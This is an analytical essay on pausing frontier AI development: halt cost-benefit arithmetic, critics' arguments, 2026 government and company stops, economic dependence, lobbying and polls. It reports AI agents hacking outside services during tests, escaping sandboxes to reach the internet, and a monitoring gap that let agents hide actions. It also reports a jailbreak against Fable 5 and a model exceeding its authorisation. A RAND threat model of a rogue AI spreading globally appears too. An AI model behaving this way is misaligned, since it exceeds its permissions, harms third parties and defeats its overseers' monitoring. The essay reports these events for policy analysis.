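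As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would prevent half of the approximately 60 million deaths that occur each year. A halt that delayed it by one year would then lead to 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the halt would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to cut it by about 3.7 points.

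If Christiano is right that a headlong rush carries roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover, and a takeover would kill everyone, a ten-year halt would need to remove less than a tenth of the danger to pass this test. If the danger were only 0.1%, even a one-year halt would fail. The calculation ignores future generations, and counting them would favour caution. It also overstates the harm a halt would do, since most proposed halts would leave existing models running and allow specialized medical ones.

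The growth lost during a halt would also accumulate. If AI raised the world's growth rate from 3% to 6% a year, a ten-year delay would leave the economy a quarter smaller at every later date than it would otherwise have been. Poorer countries might be hurt most. Astral Codex Ten, though in favour of Plan A, calls blocking technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets". It adds that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so a long enough delay could raise the total danger.

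### Hanson's argument from past alarms

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that AI deserves special treatment. In *This time is always different*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that most big changes of the past few centuries were unprecedented in some respect. Critics of each change had usually welcomed earlier ones but could describe how the new one might bring enormous losses. He says they often blocked a change in their own region for a while, and those regions did badly on average. Hanson therefore wants concrete reasons to think a technology is unusually bad before he resists it.

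He finds the arguments for halting AI inadequate. He rejects the claims that AI systems will merge into a single agent or amount to an alien species. AI systems learn from human writing, and he regards them as humanity's descendants. He would use insurance to deal with lost jobs and legal liability to discourage the worst scenarios. He accepts that AI may be more powerful than earlier technologies and bring faster change, but says the same was true of earlier technologies in their time.

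Hanson also expects a pause to become permanent. He says he has never seen a committee that had the power to block a big change until it looked beneficial, and that then allowed the change. Biologists provided at least one small exception when they paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and later resumed them under agreed safeguards. Hanson's own example of a blocked technology is nuclear energy. When a reader pointed to the many reactors in operation, he replied that the potential had been vastly larger.

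Another reader of Hanson's post objected that his evidence comes from regions that stopped while others carried on. In a global halt, no region would fall behind faster neighbours, although everyone would still go without the benefits.

A good record is also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose people had raised similar alarms about fifty technologies, and none had proved catastrophic. Under the usual statistical assumptions, that record would show with 95% confidence only that the risk from the next one is below about 6%. If the risk were 6%, a ten-year halt that removed two-thirds of it would still pass the test above. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would be alive to record a technology that had killed everyone.

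Hanson's argument means that advocates of a halt need evidence specific to AI. A story about how AI might go wrong is not enough, since critics had such stories about other technologies too. Models that cheat in training and agents that break out of tests are better evidence, though neither proves that a catastrophe is likely.

### The White House and voluntary measures

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures, and both Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence take that approach. Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce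 it.

Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the president rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The investor Marc Andreessen had earlier called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that view through the industry's lobbying.

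Companies can adopt voluntary rules at once and revise them as the technology changes, while a law may take years. Amodei recommends voluntary standards alongside legislation for this reason, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he thinks only a law can ensure wide compliance. An accord without penalties does not resolve the companies' dilemma, because a signatory that starts losing ground can leave.

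### Whether a pause would backfire

Some opponents argue that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, argued in her September 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that safety researchers would learn less if they could test their ideas only on weak models, and that other AI work would move underground or to countries with looser rules. She also thought a pause would make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely.

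The jump after a pause would come from chips and ideas that pile up while nobody trains larger models. Suppose that each year the capacity of the world's AI chips doubles and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third. After a two-year pause, a developer could start a run with (2 × 3)², or 36, times the effective compute of the last one. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level in smaller steps, with a chance to notice problems at each.

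The hardwired pause and MIRI's treaty both restrict new chips to prevent this build-up. If the stock of chips stayed constant and limits on research cut the efficiency gain to 1.5 times a year, the two-year pause would end with a jump of 2.25 times instead of 36 times.

A sudden advance may not raise the total risk either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that an early pause lowers the total risk, but this result depends on the assumption that the risk of an advance grows only in proportion to its speed. Belrose worries about the case where a sudden advance is much more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. There is not yet good evidence on which assumption is right.

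Her point about learning was stronger in 2023. Amodei compares studying alignment in the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. AI agents in 2026 can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers have much more to study without building stronger systems. Hanson still thinks a pause would teach people little, because they learn about AI mainly from experience with it. His view is too pessimistic if existing models stay in use, though some faults may appear only in more capable systems.

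The warning that work would move abroad is still a strong argument against a pause by one country. A treaty with inspections would reduce that danger but could not rule out secret projects. Belrose's argument is most convincing against a pause like the one in the 2023 letter, which would have limited training but not chips or research. Plans that limit all three would avoid much of the jump in capabilities when a pause ends, but they need far more cooperation from governments.

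### The charge of self-interest

Many people suspect that companies ask for slower progress out of self-interest. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had already filed draft papers for a share sale when Amodei's first essay appeared. The second essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which followed an offering that raised $81 billion. Romero mentions a cynical reading of the first essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". A Lawfare article about one of Amodei's earlier essays advised policymakers to consider his views but to remember his "significant skin in the game".

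In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but never how to control the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's own wording adds to the suspicion that regulation would protect established companies, since he promises that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

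Anthropic accepted a disadvantage when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, since American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. But its shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the delay did not visibly hurt its shareholders.

The content of Amodei's proposal is better evidence. He would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even when they had followed the federal rules. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also bind the leading company first and give its competitors time to catch up. Le Pogam does have a point about testing and audits, because a small challenger can less easily afford them.

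Opponents of regulation also have money at stake, and MIRI, which sells no AI, wants much stricter limits than any of the companies do. Self-interest is therefore a good reason for outsiders to check the companies' claims, but no one can tell from it whether the danger is real.

### Four open questions

Much of the disagreement between those who would halt, slow down or press on comes down to four questions:

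- **Do stops last?** Plan A's authors expect a permanent halt to collapse, whereas Hanson expects a temporary one never to end. The AI stops that companies and governments have already made offer some evidence.
- **Can economies bear them?** The answer depends on how much businesses and investors already rely on AI, and on whether a halt would spare existing services.
- **Can rivals agree?** MIRI and the AI Futures Project both need the United States and China to accept inspections. Amodei wants to try for cooperation but refuses to make American restraint depend on trust.
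- **What does history show?** Hanson sees a long record of costly mistakes in blocking technology. Supporters of a halt point to nuclear and biological weapons, which governments have restrained with some success.

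## What happened when AI was actually stopped

In 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market for almost three weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work. These episodes are the first real evidence on whether stops last and what competitors do in the meantime.

The companies stopped different stages of training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores highly.

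| Stop in 2026 | Who decided | What stopped | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US Commerce Department | Access to two Anthropic models | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| OpenAI's summer pause | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks |
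| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Public release of one model | No fixed term |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

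Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer that day. Its older models stayed in service. Stan (2026) wrote in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government had apparently never before forced a commercial AI product offline.

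The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government didn't explain any of this in its order. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

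Anthropic later tried the exploit on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every one could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and several weaker Anthropic models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named eight of the models, so others can check it. In the passages the press quoted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" without explaining why Fable 5 was more dangerous than models that stayed on sale. Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Anthropic had sued.

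On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, GovCon Wire reported. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to important new models and computing power for testing them. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland quote a letter from Lutnick saying the company would work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models.

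These changes did not address nationality, the formal subject of the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that when the controls ended, it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreign nationals out. Foreigners regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Officials probably used export law because it let them act within hours, though lawyers questioned whether that law lets the government restrict access to AI.

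Customers abroad were without Fable 5 for no longer than Americans were, but they waited longer for Mythos 5. The 26 June approval covered only US organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A foreign business that depends on an American model now has to plan for the possibility of losing access to it without notice.

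OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, kept selling GPT-5.5, but at the government's request it initially offered its next model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the administration had approved. A company that pauses voluntarily cannot slow its rivals in this way.

The order restricted access to two finished models. It didn't bar Anthropic from training others or require it to destroy anything, so the decision was easy to reverse. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and most customers could return to the models they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year would be much harder.

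### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing whether its agents could find and exploit security flaws, and the agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the tests.

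Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that an unreleased model was the main driver of the intrusion and that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's investigators found that training may have reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

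Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers secured the research systems and expanded monitoring. Smaller training runs and customer products continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported in late August that the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI says it restarted that run on 28 August. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

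On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, along with much of their internal use. It then had teams of its own agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their enclosures, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into widely used web software. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

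The pause therefore uncovered real dangers, and OpenAI could fix them without building a stronger model. This supports Amodei's view over Belrose's on how much researchers can learn during a pause.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes. A company can end its own pause without outside verification of its fixes, but rival governments would need much stronger assurance, since each could gain by quietly restarting first.

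OpenAI's competitors did not pause with it. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, the day before OpenAI resumed. OpenAI said in November that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The disadvantage was probably modest, because eleven days is between 6 and 9% of the four to six months that Fithian thinks OpenAI needed to train Astra.

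OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in late September. The company still released other models. By 6 November it had launched GPT-6 Cyber, which has a "critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to a Yicai headline.

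### Anthropic's pauses and its abandoned pledge

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The company halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, suspended its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which agents practise tasks. Mythos 5 was among the models involved in the breaches. The June order could not have prevented such an accident, because it controlled who could use the model, not how Anthropic tested it.

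The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was different, because he said no safety incident had prompted it. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

Dozens of Anthropic engineers who had been making models more capable moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Staff have also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in internal systems, though it is hard to judge what that achieved without knowing how serious they were. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause"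 and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company has postponed full internal use of one frontier model and suspended the public release of new ones.

OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay address different dangers. Pausing reinforcement learning reduces an immediate risk, because agents run code and use tools during that stage and so have opportunities to break out. Delaying pretraining, when a model only predicts text, does nothing about the agents already running, but it postpones the next large increase in ability. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement the same day with its proposal for flexible limits on superintelligence, but did not announce a delay of its own.

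Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a promise that could have required such delays. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing increasingly dangerous models, had committed Anthropic to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

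The change made commercial sense, given the prisoner's dilemma the companies face. But if the leading companies were closely matched and all adopted the same rule, none of them would ever have to pause. Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model in November, with American competitors close behind, so its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do. That makes it hard for others to plan around voluntary restraint, even when a company is more cautious than it promised.

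Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, trusts Anthropic's promises even less. He said on social media that the company had supported exactly one federal bill, an industry draft that Common Dreams says would override certain state AI laws. The draft would also prevent the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock would judge Anthropic by its lobbying rather than by Amodei's essays. The November delay also deserves some weight, since it took staff and time away from the next product.

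### What the short stops leave untested

The Commerce Department lifted its order after 18 days, and OpenAI ended both of its training pauses within weeks. Hanson's prediction that a pause would become permanent looks too strong for narrow stops with a specific fault to repair. But these were easy cases, because the companies wanted to resume, the government wanted American AI to succeed, and engineers could say what they had fixed.

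A halt that lasts until advanced AI is safe would have no such obvious end. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were secure enough, and Anthropic will do the same in January. Under a treaty, governments with conflicting interests would have to agree on when systems were secure enough.

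The stops were also too short to test the fear that capabilities will jump when a pause ends. If effective compute would jump 36-fold after a two-year pause, the same rate of improvement would produce a jump of only about 1.2-fold after a six-week delay.

One of these stops was a government acting against a single company, and the others were companies making decisions about their own models, so none required rivals to trust each other. Such stops are feasible, but a joint halt would also need inspections and some way to punish cheating, which nobody has yet tried for AI.

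### When copies are out of reach

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled access to the model. If someone had stolen a copy, or if the model had copied itself to computers elsewhere, the same order would not have stopped that copy. The copy might need only a few chips to run, and, as Barnett argues, nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines the worst case, in which a hostile AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. He considers three responses the United States might attempt alone and at short notice: damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs against the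 rogue one.

The pulse might fail to destroy the computers that matter, since buildings shield their contents and no one can measure the real effect without trying it. It would probably badly damage power grids, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and the control of industrial equipment. It might also fail, because the network has no central switch, many of its operators are outside American control, and traffic can take other routes when some connections fail. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organize that work without the internet.

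Specialised AI programs could in theory hunt down the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs. They would do less collateral damage, but nobody knows how to build reliable ones, and they might themselves escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably. His analysis is preliminary, and he is pessimistic largely because he assumes an extremely capable AI. A weaker system might not be able to work around a broken network. If the authorities knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power there. Vermeer prefers this local measure where it is possible, but his study does not cover it. For the extreme case, he urges governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis and to put most of their effort into preventing one.

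## Economic dependence

Stopping a technology usually gets harder as people come to rely on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads, something the authorities could see and deal with. Congestion and exhaust fumes became serious later, when cities had grown up around the car.

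Collingridge wanted people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could notice early and correct easily, since they can't foresee the harm. Barnett's advice to track chips and keep the supply chain concentrated applies the same idea to AI.

AI doesn't fit the dilemma perfectly. Researchers warned of extinction long before any system could do much, so the possible harm is less of a surprise, though they still disagree widely about the odds. The cost of control has also risen unusually early because, as Barnett points out, investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. A halt can therefore be expensive before anyone knows how dangerous or useful the technology will be.

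### Money committed in advance

The four largest American spenders on data centres raised their spending plans during 2026, according to figures from their results collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table shows planned capital spending for the year, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
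| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–740 |

The cost of halting AI development is the income that data centres and their chips would no longer earn, since the money already spent on them is gone either way. How much income is lost depends on which activities stop. The chips that train models can also run them, so a data centre could keep earning during a pause in training if enough customers wanted its services.

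A pause might even help the owners of existing equipment. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs close to $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly because faster ones replace them, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). If a pause also stopped the production of better chips, the old ones would stay competitive for longer.

Contracts for future capacity are harder to escape. Anthropic has agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of these agreements are conditional, so the total could be lower. The full amount is about twelve years of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

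Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and also own part of the company. If Anthropic stopped buying, they would lose a customer and their investment would lose value.

### Growth and share prices

AI investment supplied between 20% and 40% of US economic growth in 2025, according to the LessWrong essay *we need a hardware moratorium now*. The essay also cites a Deutsche Bank warning that the country would have been "close to recession" without that investment. The growth figure is second-hand and depends heavily on how economists treat imports, because statisticians count a chip made in Taiwan as American investment but then subtract it as an import.

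Growth also depends on how fast investment rises, so AI spending would stop adding to growth if it stayed at its present level. The four companies invested $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Over a full year, that increase would be about $376 billion, or just over 1% of the roughly $32 trillion US economy. A halt that returned spending to its 2025 level would reduce demand by up to that much. The direct effect on American output would be smaller, because many of the chips come from abroad and the companies also build in other countries.

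The *hardware moratorium* essay predicts that a halt would cause a severe correction and probably a recession, but argues for stopping now because the damage will be greater once more of the economy relies on AI. According to AP, President Trump uses the same dependence as a reason to continue, since he regards the industry as an engine of the stock market.

Ordinary savers increasingly have a stake in that market. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and closed the day valued at about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Analysts expected index funds, which buy whatever a stock index contains, to acquire up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Many people will therefore own part of Anthropic through a pension without having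 chosen to.

Investors don't always want more spending, though. At the end of October the four big spenders lost about $900 billion of market value in one day. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the fall largely to worries about the cost of AI. Google, Meta and Amazon had together spent $45 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in. If all of them could cut back at once, some shareholders might be relieved.

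The blog Continuations argues that a joint slowdown would be good for every AI company, because businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do and each new model costs more while bringing in less. That may be true of companies that sell AI services, but it can't be true of chipmakers and data center builders, which earn their money from the expansion itself.

### Customers and users

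Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, an annual rate of about $67 billion. The half-year figure comes from a filing with the US market regulator, so it is much more reliable than any figure available for OpenAI.

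OpenAI's revenue figures come only from leaks. One of Reuters' sources said in October that revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. In late September, Axios had already put the rate near $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. Axios may have been given the December forecast rather than the current rate, but outsiders cannot know which figure is right until OpenAI publishes accounts.

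More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each bring Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Consumers have adopted AI even faster. In October 2025, Altman said 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. A year later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini assistant had reached a billion users, the Israeli news site Ynet reported.

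A modest share of American businesses use AI. That share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). These figures understate the economy's exposure, because most firms are small and the survey counts a plumber and a bank equally. Even so, they suggest that most American firms could still manage without AI.

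Customers can also use a product without depending on it. When they lost Fable 5 in June, most could go back to an older model. Losing every model would hurt them much more, especially if they had already dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Such dependence can grow quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier.

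### Political spending by the industry

Rich companies can also spend money to prevent a halt. The best-known industry group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It had raised more than $140 million by spring 2026, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026). Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* explains that the group backs candidates from both parties who want one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws.

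Its first major target was Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had supported AI regulation and was running for Congress. An affiliated committee spent over $8 million against him, and he lost, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

The group did less well in November. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, though it had put most of its money into safe races. Two Republicans it had helped in their primaries, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina and Aaron Flint of Montana, lost to Democrats. Money probably has more effect in a primary, where few people vote and many know little about the candidates. Bores's defeat may still make other politicians wary of the subject.

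Some of the industry's money goes to supporters of more government oversight of AI. One of them, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Groups that want a halt to AI development, not just oversight, have much less money. In early December, a new organization called Irreplaceable began a campaign to stop all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. AP puts its budget at seven figures.

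Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent far more than any of these groups. El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026) estimates his total from public filings. Most of the money went to general Republican committees, and Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, so counting the total as lobbying against a slowdown would be misleading.

### Ending training and ending inference

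Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 allow a rough comparison between a training-only pause and a complete shutdown. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure and made an operating loss of $0.7 billion, which leaves about $8 billion for salaries and everything else. The split between training and inference has to be assumed. The example below makes four assumptions:

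- Half of the compute bill pays for training and research.
- Anthropic can stop paying for compute it no longer uses.
- Other costs stay the same.
- All competitors stop too, so customers have no better model to switch to.

| Billions of dollars in six months | As reported | Training stops | Inference stops too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16.3 | 16.3 | 0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | 4.5 | 0 |
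| Other operating costs | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Operating result | −0.7 | +3.8 | −8.0 |

Pausing only training would turn the loss into a profit. If training took 30% of the compute instead of half, the profit would be $2 billion, and at 70% it would be $5.6 billion. The pause would have to end experiments as well as final training runs to achieve most of the saving, because *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes that one frontier run costs $1.5 billion, only about a sixth of Anthropic's compute bill for the half-year.

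The second assumption is probably too generous, given Anthropic's long contracts. If Anthropic had to pay for all its compute and could not use or resell the spare capacity, a training pause would save it nothing, and a complete shutdown would cost it $17 billion every six months.

The fourth assumption matters even more. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to the strength of rival models. A company that paused alone could expect to lose customers to its rivals. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, that the company would pace development only if the whole industry did. That was too pessimistic, because Anthropic postponed its next training run by itself a month later, but the delay was six weeks, which costs much less than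 a pause of several years.

The effect on share prices would be very different from the effect on income. At $1.3 trillion, Anthropic's market value was about 19 times its yearly revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth. Ending training might raise the company's adjusted operating margin from 11%, its third-quarter level, to about 35%. If revenue stayed at $67 billion, the company paid 21% of its profit in tax, and investors valued it at 15 times its after-tax profit, it would be worth about $280 billion. Shareholders would lose nearly four-fifths of the value of their shares, even though every customer kept the service.

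The fall would be smaller if businesses went on adopting the existing models, as Continuations expects. On the same assumptions, revenue would have to grow to about $310 billion a year to justify $1.3 trillion, which seems unlikely if the models never improve. Revenue could also shrink if the pause allowed weaker developers to catch up with the leaders, because customers could then choose among many similar models and prices would fall.

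The companies that supply the expansion would lose income as well as market value. Chipmakers would sell less, and lenders might not recover their loans for unfinished data centres. A plan that gave suppliers something else to sell, such as inference-only chips, would reduce their losses and might persuade some of them to support it. Their support could help, as industry support helped the ozone agreement.

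For a training-only pause, the main economic obstacle today is the money investors have bet on future progress. Barnett favours leaving existing models in use because that would lower the economic cost and make a pause politically easier. Dependence on existing AI services matters more for a full shutdown.

### What the polls measure

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". This shows wide unease, but people who gave that answer might want anything from stricter tests to a permanent ban. The answer is also easy to give, because the question doesn't mention a recession or a fall in pension savings.

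A more relevant poll, which the Future of Life Institute commissioned in the autumn of 2025, also found that 64% of Americans thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for this position, so the poll's wording deserves some suspicion. The result also concerns superhuman AI, and many respondents may not have thought of the chatbots they use as steps towards it.

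Voters seem to care about AI and data centres. In an NBC exit poll at the November midterms, 56% said that the two had been a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But the question combined two issues that can be separate, and a voter who wanted more data centres could have given the same answer.

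### The data-centre votes

On 3 November, voters in ten states also decided more than 40 local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 40 results in favour of restrictions and one against, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 in favour and one against. In both counts, the exception is Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require public hearings before the council approves large industrial projects.

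The restrictions varied. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres outright with more than three-quarters of the vote. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Other places capped electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days.

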